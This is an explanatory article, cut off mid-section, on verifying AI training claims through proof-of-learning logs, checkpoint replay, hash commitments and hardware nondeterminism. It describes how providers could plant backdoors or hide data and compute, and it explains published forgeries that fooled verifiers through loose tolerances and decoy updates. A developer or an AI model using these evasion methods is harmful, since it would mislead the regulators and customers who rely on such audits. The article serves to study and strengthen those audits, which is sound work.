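# Verifying how an AI model was trained: proof-of-learning, training records and hardware attestation

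## What a claim about training says, and why it is hard to check

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's account of how it made a model. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. The developer sets the weights by training, a long automatic process that adjusts them a little at a time against example data. The developer may later report what data, goal and computing power it used, but the finished file is not enough to confirm this account. Since 2021, researchers have proposed ways to check it. In these proposals, which borrow their terms from cryptography, the prover is the party that claims to have trained a model in a certain way, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim.

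*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was written with model owners in mind, such as a company that needs to prove it trained a model that has leaked. Customers who pay others to train for them need to check the provider's work. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) imagine an education start-up that hires a provider to adapt a model with 70 billion weights to its teaching material. The provider could slip in misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) or save money by training too little. *ReplayAudit* (2026) is a recent scheme for such customers. Scientists want to know whether a reported advance comes from a new method or from undeclared data, but Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that readers can rarely afford to repeat the run. Laws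 such as the EU AI Act require documentation, but Aguirre and Millet (2024) observe in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that regulators still have to trust the provider's word. Treaty inspectors would have the hardest job. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) compares it to nuclear inspection, because permitted and forbidden training run on the same chips, just as the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

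### One step of training, many times over

A run starts from an architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections that determines how many weights there are and how the model uses them. The developer fills in the initial weights, usually with random numbers, sometimes with a copy of an earlier model. Then a loop begins. The computer takes a batch, a small portion of the data, runs the model on it, and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It calculates the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Then it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia and colleagues write the step in this form:

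Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here Wᵢ stands for all the weights after step i, L for the average loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step length.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. If w is 2 and the batch holds one example, with input 3 and desired output 9, the model outputs 6. The squared-error loss is 9, and its gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update moves the weight from 2 to 2.18, which raises the output to 6.54 and lowers the loss to about 6.

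Large runs mostly use an update rule with a memory. The common rule AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale each move. These averages are the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma therefore describe a step as a function that takes weights, optimizer state and batch, and returns new weights and a new state:

(Wᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(Wᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

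Anyone who wants to recompute a step needs all three inputs, and the exact f.

That last condition is demanding. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives what may be the fullest record of a language model's training so far, for a model of 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained in 80,957 steps. The batch size changed twice. The learning rate rose for 667 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak. A safety rule skipped five updates each time the gradient grew too large, which happened twice, first at step 1,782. A verifier who knew everything except that rule would compute different weights from that step on.

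Developers usually train a language model further after this first phase. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The training loop is much the same, but the batches now contain text that the model wrote after the run began.

### The claims inside a disclosure

A description of a training run contains several claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true. The examples in the middle column below come from the record that Donaghy and colleagues published, and those in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

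| Claim | Example from Open-1B | How a developer could depart from such a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | 24 layers, 1.61 billion weights | It serves customers a smaller model |
| Starting weights | Random numbers from a published seed | It starts from a copy of a rival's model |
| Data included | 400 billion tokens (word fragments) from four public collections | It trains on less than it advertises |
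| Data excluded | No code files without a permissive licence | It adds copyrighted or dangerous material |
| Objective or reward | Predict the next token, with a small stabilising penalty | It also rewards praise of a product |
| Settings | AdamW, peak learning rate 0.00045, a set batch schedule | It uses a lower learning rate in some steps |
| Total compute | 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 27.8 days | It leaves out weeks of work to stay under a legal threshold |
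| Nothing else | The listed steps alone produce the published weights | It adds a short last round on undeclared data |

The claims differ in how much a verifier must see. One batch can support the claim that a certain book was in the training data, but the claim that the book was absent concerns every batch in the run, so it means little unless the record is complete. A claimed upper limit on compute also depends on a complete record. Completeness is the claim in the last row, and a prover has the least evidence for it.

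Claims about architecture are the easiest to check, because anyone who holds the weights can count them and read off the shapes of the layers. Customers who can use a model only through a paid interface cannot do this. The weights are poor evidence for most other claims, since many different training histories could produce the same weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the crudest forgery, in which the prover claims that its "random" initial weights happened to be the final ones.

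Inspecting the declared data is not enough to verify a claim about training. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, note that a dataset may be free of harmful material and still not be the one the developer used. Testing the finished model is not enough either. Some methods plant traces in the data and look for them later in the model's answers, but *OVIG* (2026) points out that such traces do not by themselves establish that a provider followed the declared process. Tests may also miss a backdoor, which may need only a few data points, too few to change the model's general behaviour much.

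Training claims are hard to check even when a developer is completely open. A few projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, release data, code and recipe along with the weights, so a sceptic could run the recipe again and compare the results. But Choi and colleagues calculate that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers together. The results would also normally not match, even if the developer had told the truth.

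### Why two honest runs end in different weights

During training, computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

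Real machines keep more digits and make smaller errors of the same sort. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, then subtracts 10²⁰, and gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. When the company added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero.

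Training consists largely of long sums, and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of it, split each sum among many small cores. In some operations, each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. This affects fewer operations than people often assume. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. Among the operations common in language models, it names only one where avoiding the timing problem slows the computation a lot. That operation is in the gradient calculation for attention, the part of the model that relates words to each other. *DASH* (2026) traces the variation in this calculation to partial sums that several processors add to one shared total.

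Switching to another type of chip causes further differences, because GPU models have different numbers of cores and different memory, and so split up the same sum differently. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version, the random seed and the order of the data, switched on every deterministic option, and still got different weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same bits every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on any machine and is what a verifier with its own hardware needs.

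Errors in the last digit can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice under identical conditions, except that they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. The two models differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Both ended at about 90% accuracy, but they were different models. In a larger set of runs, models that differed only through low-level rounding noise disagreed on 10.5% of test images, compared with 10.7% for models with entirely different random starting weights.

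It is less clear how long this sensitivity lasts. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that it diminishes rapidly after an early chaotic phase, but Summers and Dinneen saw nearly full variation even when they introduced the noise only after 50 of 500 passes. The experiments measured different things, and both used models far smaller than today's.

<br>

A verifier can respond by replaying short stretches instead of whole runs. It starts from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights that the prover saved during training) and recomputes the steps to the next one. It accepts any difference between its result and the saved weights that is below a tolerance, the largest gap it will attribute to hardware noise. Alternatively, engineers can remove the noise, although this makes the computation somewhat slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026)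 reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek did this for its V4 model.

### Fixing the record in advance

Replay is of little use if the prover can rewrite its records once it knows what the verifier will ask. The prover can guard against this, with little computation, by publishing a hash of its dataset before training, which commits it to that dataset. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says a commitment must be binding, so that the prover cannot later substitute different data, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data until the prover discloses it. A bare hash is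 binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who guesses the file can hash the guess and compare. Hashing the file together with a secret random number prevents this.

If the prover publishes a single hash of the whole dataset, the verifier needs all the data to check one batch. A Merkle tree, which is a hash of hashes, avoids this. Suppose the dataset has eight batches. The prover hashes each batch to get h1 to h8, hashes these in pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78, and hashes those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678. The hash of the last two is the root, and the prover publishes only that. When the verifier asks about batch 3, the prover hands over the batch and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier computes h3 from the batch, h34 from h3 and h4, h1234 from h12 and h34, and then the root from h1234 and h5678. If this root matches the published one, batch 3 belongs to the committed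 dataset, and the contents of the other seven batches have stayed private. The proof grows very slowly with the number of batches. For 80,957 batches, one per step of Open-1B, it takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes with a common hash function.

The proof establishes that the batch was in the committed dataset. Whether the prover ever trained on it is a separate matter.

Commitments to weights work the same way, and rounding noise can cause false disputes. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer and an auditor each build a Merkle tree over their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare branches, halving the search each time, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. But a hash doesn't measure how close two sets of weights are, so if rounding changes one bit in one weight, the root changes and the search finds a dispute even though both parties were honest.

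### What a check has to achieve

Cryptographers judge a scheme by its completeness, meaning that an honest prover passes, and its soundness, meaning that a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability. Choi and colleagues apply both properties to training data. The verifier should accept a true record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, reject any false record that an adversary could feasibly compute, where both δs are far below one half. Loosening the verifier's tolerance makes honest developers less likely to fail because of their hardware, but it also makes forgery easier.

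Soundness also depends on how many steps are false. Suppose a verifier replays 300 randomly chosen steps out of 80,957, and that replaying a false step always exposes it. If 1% of the steps are false, the verifier has about a 5% chance of missing them all. That may be good enough in practice, because Shavit assumes a prover that will cheat only if it expects to look compliant afterwards. But if only one step is false, the chance of missing it is 99.6%, and a 0.4% chance of detection won't deter someone who needs just one step to plant a backdoor.

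Shavit says a practical system should cost little, avoid leaking the prover's weights, data or methods, and withstand cheating even by government hackers. These requirements conflict. Repeating the whole run would catch the most cheating, but it would take as much compute as the original training and expose all the prover's secrets. Checking only a few sampled steps takes much less compute but misses small changes. Donaghy and colleagues let any number of volunteers share the work of checking every step, which is possible only because Gensyn published everything. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, weights and code and will keep them safe, but rival states are unlikely to trust each other that far. Cryptographic proofs can protect the secrets, but Liu and Sharma judge that proofs of training are usually too slow to be practical.

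How strong the protection must be depends on who might cheat. Jia and colleagues set out to stop forgers who use less computing power than the original training took. That suits ownership disputes, since a thief gains little from a forgery that takes as much computing power as training a new model. A developer hiding a dataset from a regulator has already trained the model and may be quite willing to use as much computing power again to produce a convincing false record.

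## Proof-of-learning in 2021: replaying a log of checkpoints

Jia and colleagues were the first to work out such a check in full, and they called it proof-of-learning. The prover keeps a log while it trains, and the verifier later replays parts of it. Jia and colleagues intended the method for two uses. The first is a dispute over a leaked model, where the verifier is a court or arbitrator and the forger is a thief who holds the final weights. The second is distributed training, where a model owner spreads the work over other people's machines. Each worker receives a few batches, trains for some steps and sends back new weights. The owner verifies the results because a worker may return wrong ones, through a fault or on purpose.

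In both cases, only the party that ran the training knows the intermediate weights, because training is noisy and nobody can guess them in advance. Jia and colleagues assume that a forger has the final weights, the architecture, the training data and the settings, but not the order of the batches, the random seeds or the hardware noise. This assumption fits a thief well, but not a developer who wants to mislead a regulator, since the developer chose the seeds and the batch order and has the true log.

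### What the prover records

The log has four parts, written (W, I, H, A), and each part is a list ordered by training step:

- W holds saved copies of the weights.
- I holds the indices of the examples in each batch.
- H holds a hash of each batch, which the paper calls a signature.
- A holds auxiliary information: the architecture, the optimizer (the update rule), the loss function, and settings such as the learning rate at each step.

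Keeping this log requires no change to the training. At the start of each epoch, which is one full pass through the data, the software shuffles the examples into batches. At every step it updates the weights and records the indices, the hash and the settings. It also saves the weights at every k-th step and leaves that entry empty at the other steps. When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief who copies the published file cannot read it or show an earlier date.

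The verifier first checks the signature, decrypts the log and tests the starting weights. It then calculates how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and, in each epoch, picks the Q intervals with the largest moves. For each of these, it confirms that the data match the recorded hashes and replays the k steps. If any result lies outside the tolerance δ, it rejects the whole log.

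Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, give a compact definition of a valid log. It is a sequence of weights and batches (Wᵢ, xᵢ) such that, for every i,

d(Wᵢ₊₁, g(Wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ δ

Here g is the update rule and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. If the prover saves only every k-th checkpoint, g stands for k steps and xᵢ for k batches. The definition applies to every entry, although the verifier replays only some. It requires only that neighbouring entries be consistent with each other, however the prover produced them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) conclude in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a successful replay shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, because many different sets of weights lie within δ of the replayed result.

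A prover with private data can publish the hashes and hold back the examples until the verifier asks for them. With E epochs of S steps each, the expected share of the dataset that the prover must reveal is 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ. Over 200 epochs of 390 steps, replaying even one step per epoch would reveal about 40% of the data. If a language model is trained on its data only once, the expected share is Qk/S, which is also the share of the run that the verifier replays.

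### Testing the starting weights

A thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and pass off the stolen weights as a random initialization. Every interval in that log could replay perfectly, so the verifier also has to check that the starting weights are random.

Jia and colleagues require the prover to name the method used to set the initial weights, chosen from a public list. The standard methods draw each layer's weights from a known distribution, usually normal or uniform. The verifier applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. For every possible value, the test compares the share of weights below that value with the share expected under the claimed distribution, and it takes the largest gap. It converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the weights did come from the claimed distribution. The verifier rejects the log if any layer's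 p-value falls below a set threshold.

The test can detect even a little training. At a 1% significance level, one of the two models in the experiments failed after 7 updates on average and the other after a single update, when both were barely better than random guessing. But honest provers can also fail if the verifier checks many layers. If it rejects a 20-layer model whenever any layer fails at the 1% level, it will reject about 18% of truly random starts, so it needs a stricter level for each layer.

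A more serious weakness is that the test checks only the distribution of the weights, not their positions, so swapping two weights within a layer doesn't change the result. Choi and colleagues think such tests are loose enough that an adversary could choose convenient starting weights that still look random. Their scheme requires the prover to generate the starting weights from a seed, so that the verifier can regenerate and compare them.

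Weights that come from earlier training fail the test for a random start by design, yet developers often start from an existing model. Jia and colleagues therefore propose a chain of trust, in which the prover also supplies the earlier model's log and, if that model had a trained start too, the log of the one before it, back to a random start. An honest chain passes only if every log in it passes, so the chances multiply. If each log passes with probability 95%, a chain of five passes only 77% of the time. The chain also cannot be completed if the developer of any earlier model kept no log. Recent schemes for customised models avoid these problems by taking the starting file as given. For example, the *ReplayAudit* experiments begin from a fixed public version of Qwen2.5-7B. A verifier can confirm that the prover used that file but learns nothing about how it was made.

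### Setting the tolerance

Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 to sort small pictures into 10 classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and the larger ResNet-50 to sort them into 100 classes (CIFAR-100). Each dataset has 50,000 training images, and each run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps.

Jia and colleagues measured replay error relative to a reference distance, which is the distance between two models that share an architecture, a dataset and an initialization method but have different starting weights and a different batch order. An error close to 1 on this scale means that the replayed model is about as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The figures below are theirs and use straight-line distance.

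| Replayed stretch | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run, deterministic options on | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Replaying the whole run with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order still produced widely different final weights. The deterministic options available at the time helped with one model but not the other, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Exact replay became practical only later. Replaying single steps, however, worked very well.

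The tolerance must be above the largest honest replay error and well below the reference distance. The blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets it at one hundredth of the reference distance. For ResNet-20, whose reference distance was about 71, that gives a tolerance of about 0.7, compared with a one-step replay error of about 0.07. The original paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, using the average size of a few updates. This is risky because if the tolerance is as large as an update, a one-step interval will pass even if the weights in the log do not change.

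Measuring the reference distance takes two complete training runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the verifier calibrates the tolerance on its own full training run, and the whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, even for models with at most 500,000 weights. Choi and colleagues avoid the need for full runs by dividing the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the interval, which the verifier can calculate from the log and the replay.

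A single fixed tolerance also rests on the 2021 scheme's assumption that noise has the same distribution at every step, which Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) call an oversimplification in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Measurements in *OVIG*, where the verifier compares gradients instead of weights, support them. Honest differences were typically larger early in training than later. If weights behave the same way, a tolerance generous enough for the first steps will be too generous for the rest.

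The 2021 experiments provide little evidence about how well replay works when the verifier's chips differ from the prover's. Jia and colleagues list working across different chips as a requirement, but their replay errors combine the noise from all sources. The *OVIG* team tested it more directly, using ten GPUs and language, image-recognition and image-generation models. They calibrated the acceptance limits in a short early run. The verifier wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals when the settings stayed fixed, and at most 1.1% when the limits were reused for other datasets, input lengths and verifier GPUs.

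### How often to save, and what to replay

A larger k means storing fewer checkpoints, but noise builds up over more steps between them, so the tolerance may have to be looser. Jia and colleagues found that the error stayed well below 1 even when they saved only one checkpoint per epoch. They concluded that a prover need not store anything extra, since developers commonly save that often anyway.

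That is true, but it makes verification expensive. A prover who saves every k steps stores S/k checkpoints per epoch, and a verifier who replays Q intervals per epoch repeats a share Qk/S of the training. Multiplying the two gives Q, whatever the value of k. With Q = 1 and 390 steps per epoch, the options look like this:

| Checkpoints per epoch | Steps between them | Share of training replayed |
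|---|---|---|
| 390 | 1 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 39 | 10% |
| 1 | 390 | 100% |

With one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch is a single interval, and the verifier has to repeat the entire run. The scheme can keep either storage or verification compute low, but not both.

Jia and colleagues check the largest steps first because honest training proceeds in small steps, to avoid overshooting, whereas a forger who skips work has to cover the missing distance with a larger jump. They tested this by forging a log. They trained a finished model for one more epoch to get a genuine log of the end of a run, then trained a new model from a random start for a while to get a genuine beginning, and joined the two. Every step in the combined log was real except the jump in the middle. That jump was about as large as the reference distance and far larger than any honest update, so checking the largest step in each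 epoch would find it. A verifier who replayed the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

They also saw that a forger who knows Q could raise the learning rate to add Q real but very large updates to each epoch, so that the verifier checks only those. They suggested using a larger Q, adding some random checks, and occasionally testing the model's accuracy, which very large updates would probably reduce. Nguyen and colleagues choose what to check entirely at random, and only after the prover has committed to its checkpoints.

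### Storage for a large model

The logs in these experiments were small. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so a checkpoint at four bytes per weight takes about 1.1 megabytes, and saving one at each of the 78,000 steps would take about 84 gigabytes. Jia and colleagues halved the storage needed by saving each weight in two bytes.

Meta's Llama 3 405B, a recent model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint takes 810 gigabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints take 810 terabytes.

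This covers only the weights, but replaying AdamW also requires the optimizer state. The *ReplayAudit* checkpoints also include the step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives a checkpoint size of 980 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, or 14 bytes per weight. At that rate, one full checkpoint of the 405-billion-weight model takes up 5.67 terabytes, and 1,000 take up 5.67 petabytes.

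A large developer could afford this storage. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, 5.67 petabytes would cost about $113,000 a month. Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 H100 chips, which would cost as much in about three and a half hours at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Moving the data is harder. Meta's engineers describe bursts of checkpoint writing that saturated their storage network for short periods. To check one interval, the verifier would have to receive about 6.5 terabytes, consisting of the full state at the start and the weights at the end. The verifier would also need hardware that can train a model of this size.

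Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by having the prover publish a Merkle root of its checkpoints after each epoch. The verifier then selects the intervals it wants to check, and the prover deletes the other checkpoints. This used 5 to 17 times less space than keeping every checkpoint. The developer of a language model trained for only one epoch would have to publish roots more often, perhaps once a day, to save any space.

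### Why forging looked as expensive as training

Jia and colleagues wanted verifying a log to take no more computation than training the model, and forging one to take at least as much as training. They considered several ways in which someone who had stolen the final weights might forge a log.

One is to recreate the original log exactly. They model each step as

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ

where zₜ is the hardware noise. If the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution, the uncertainty about the path, measured as entropy, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible paths then grows exponentially, and after thousands of steps the thief has practically no chance of hitting the right one.

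The thief could instead make up a different log by working backwards from the final weights. To undo one step, it must find the earlier weights that satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0

Reversing a training step is difficult because the gradient depends on the weights that the thief is trying to find. In the earlier one-weight example, where a step moved w from 2 to 2.18, the thief can solve 0.82w + 0.54 = 2.18 to get w = 2. No such formula is known for a deep network, so the thief has to guess the earlier weights, calculate the gradient at the guess, and improve the guess. Each attempt takes at least as much computation as a training step, so reversing a step should never take less computation than performing it.

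In experiments, Jia and colleagues ran 50 training steps backwards. The replay errors were 0.048 for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, many times the one-step errors from honest training, and the starting weights they reached failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. On a smaller network, running backwards needed at least ten times as many gradients as ordinary training, and taking bigger backward steps to save work made the errors grow quickly.

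In a third approach, the attacker trains forwards from a random start and adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards the stolen ones. A replay would reproduce these steps only if the log included the penalty. Including it would expose the forgery, because the penalty contains the final weights, which an honest trainer could not have known at the start.

This is good evidence against the forgeries that the team tried, but it is not a proof. The team could state its central claim only as a conjecture, which covers only attempts to run training backwards by solving equations numerically. A forger doesn't need to solve these equations exactly, because the verifier accepts anything within δ. By 2022 other researchers had published a forgery that took less computation, and Fang and colleagues, largely the same group as in 2021, found more efficient ones.

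### What an accepted log would have established

If the security claim had held, an accepted log would have tied a released model to one particular training history. The verifier would have run the declared architecture itself. In the intervals it replayed, a loss function or learning rate more than slightly different from the declared one would have pushed the result outside the tolerance. The hashed batches would have accounted for the recorded changes in the weights. Claims about excluded data would have benefited most. Because the log would have explained every change from the random start to the released weights, a regulator could have searched the declared data for a forbidden text and treated its absence as evidence that the model was not trained on it.

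Small changes could still have gone undetected, because a short round of training on a few poisoned examples may hardly move the weights and would tend to rank near the bottom of the verifier's list. The log also covers only one model. Abandoned runs and other models are not recorded in it, so it does not establish an upper limit on the total computing power a developer used.

A log also does not show where the training data came from. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot link a model to an imitation of it. A competitor who trains a new model from a random start on the original's answers has done real training, so the log would be genuine.

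## Why forged logs could pass, and the repairs of 2021 to 2025

The conjecture that forging a log takes as much computation as training failed within the year. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) made false logs that passed verification and took less time to produce than real ones. This attack is called spoofing.

The forgeries relied on two features of the 2021 scheme. The verifier accepted any replay that ended within a fixed distance of the next checkpoint, and the threat model allowed the forger to alter the training data before hashing it. A forger could therefore fit the data to checkpoints that no training had produced. The altered images looked unchanged. The forgeries also passed when the owner and the forger used separate parts of the dataset, so the verifier could not expose them by comparing the two sets of images.

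For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, forged logs of 1,000 to 6,000 steps passed and took less time to make than the honest log of 78,000 steps. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the range was 1,500 to 4,000 steps. For ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, it was 500 to 18,000 steps, against 20,200 in the honest log. Zhang and colleagues argue that the verifier could not stop this by demanding a minimum number of steps. Their argument is convincing for the ImageNet model but less so for ResNet-20, where the longest forgery that saved time had only a thirteenth as many steps as the honest log.

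The original group was not persuaded at first. In the 2022 blog post *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues granted that the scheme had weaknesses but questioned the experiments. Zhang and colleagues had reported replay errors about ten times smaller than those in the 2021 paper, even for honest logs. The original group could get errors that small only by making and checking a log on the same machine. It suspected that Zhang's team had done so, but had not received any code to check this. Zhang's team had also let the forger choose the interval between checkpoints, which the verifier is supposed to set. With checkpoints every 10 steps instead of every 100, the forgery failed on CIFAR-100. The original group concluded that hashing the data instead of publishing them, and timestamping the log, would greatly reduce the threat.

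Later that year, much the same group published stronger forgeries. In their full paper, Fang and colleagues reproduced the main result of Zhang's team at the longer interval, then broke the scheme in two new ways, neither of which depended on the owner's data or on a convenient interval. They estimated that the less demanding of the two takes less than a fortieth of the computation of the earlier forgery. It needs at most one forward pass (one run of the model on a batch) per interval. An honest training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so an honest interval of 100 steps takes about as much as 300. They demonstrated both new forgeries on the ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 models from the 2021 paper.

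### Why a fixed tolerance fails

Fang and colleagues trace the failures to two separate tasks in verification. The verifier must confirm that the declared training would produce each recorded update, and must also establish precedence, meaning that the log's holder trained the model first.

A fixed tolerance undermines the check on updates because it ignores how far the weights were supposed to move. Suppose the tolerance is 0.7. If the log records a move of 5 units and the replay ends 0.6 units from the recorded endpoint, the replay has confirmed most of the move. But if the log records a move of 0.01 and the replay goes 0.01 in the opposite direction, the two endpoints are only 0.02 apart. The verifier accepts the log even though the declared data push the weights the wrong way. Replaying more intervals does not help. Fang and colleagues let the verifier replay the entire log with a tolerance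 below 1% of the reference distance, and the forgery still passed.

Lowering the tolerance for all steps would reject honest provers. Fang and colleagues prove that each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts honest updates at any required rate, and a largest tolerance that keeps the acceptance of false updates within any permitted rate. If the smallest exceeds the largest, no tolerance meets both requirements. The proofs don't provide a way to calculate these values, because they depend on the noise of the particular hardware and software.

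As a practical improvement, they scale the tolerance to the update. If g is the recorded move and g′ the replayed one, the verifier accepts when

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖·‖ means length and α is a constant. In the example above, with α = 1, the limit falls from 0.7 to 0.01 and the verifier rejects the false update. This rule stopped both the main forgery of Zhang's team and the cheaper of the two new ones, and it still accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. Choi and colleagues measure error in much the same way. But α = 1 is still generous, since it allows the two moves to point up to 60 degrees apart, and Fang and colleagues do not claim that a cleverer forger would fail.

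*OVIG* replaces the single distance because one number can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. After replaying an interval, the verifier uses the same batch to calculate the gradient at the replayed endpoint and at the recorded one. It ranks the differences between the two gradients by size and compares them, at 23 percentiles, with limits measured on honest runs. *OVIG* tests this method against an attacker who knows the limits and stays inside them while trying to change particular answers the model gives. Such attacks passed the 2021 scheme even with a checkpoint at every step, but none passed the new check, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. This is the best experimental result so far for approximate replay, on models of up to 4 billion weights. However, the limits are empirical rather than proven, and the paper does not cover attacks on the optimizer state.

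### Why checking the largest updates fails

Fang and colleagues carried out the attack that Jia and colleagues had foreseen, in which a forger uses large, genuine updates as decoys to keep the verifier from checking the forged ones. The verifier replayed the five largest updates in each epoch and picked the decoys every time. The forger needs to do only about as much real training as the verifier replays, so reducing the compute needed for verification also reduces the compute needed for this forgery.

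To check only some of the updates safely, a verifier would need what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset, a selection certain to include a false update if the log has any. Finding one smaller than the whole log requires knowing which updates the final weights depend on, and nobody knows how to determine that for deep networks. An update's size alone does not show whether the final weights depend on it.

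If the verifier chooses intervals at random after the prover has committed to its log, decoys no longer work because the forger cannot know where to put them. The verifier can still miss false steps if there are only a few. Random selection also needs a sound tolerance, because the verifier will find nothing if the forged intervals all pass.

### Does knowing the final weights make another path easier to find?

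The forgeries described so far contain invalid updates that the verifier fails to notice. Even a perfect check on updates would leave open whether a thief could construct a different log, valid at every step, that ends in the stolen weights. The 2021 scheme needs this to cost at least as much as training. Fang and colleagues write the requirement as

E[C(F(D, W))] ≥ E[C(P)]

where D is the dataset, W the final weights, F any method of constructing a valid log from them, P a log from honest training, C the cost and E an average.

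Whether this holds is an unsolved problem in learning theory. For simple models with a single best set of weights, everyone who trains to the end gets the same weights, so a thief can produce a valid log just by training. Deep networks have many good sets of final weights, and training can reach each of them in many ways. A thief knows the final weights in advance, which the honest trainer did not, but nobody has proved whether this makes a valid log easier to produce than by honest training.

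The experiments suggest that it does not, at least with known methods. Independent ResNet-20 runs ended about 71 units apart, although the weight vectors were only about 55 units long, so a thief will not hit the stolen weights by chance. Fang and colleagues took an unrelated model and tested whether a training step on any single training image would bring it closer to the target. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Inventing data also failed, because making the training look normal conflicted with approaching the target. A special update rule brought the model steadily closer, but it was still far away after as much computation as honest training.

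Repeating honest training until a run happens to need unusually little compute would not save a thief work either. Suppose the compute used by honest runs has a standard deviation of 5% of the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of runs can use half the average or less, and a thief would need at least 110 attempts for a two-in-three chance of getting one. Fang and colleagues believe that no low-compute method currently exists, but they conclude that nobody can prove the scheme secure until researchers understand optimisation in deep learning better.

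### Comparing rival records

In an ownership dispute, the verifier only has to decide which claimant has the better log, not whether any log is genuine. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a scheme on this basis in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. They assume a forger who has the final model, the owner's data, the training program and even the random seed.

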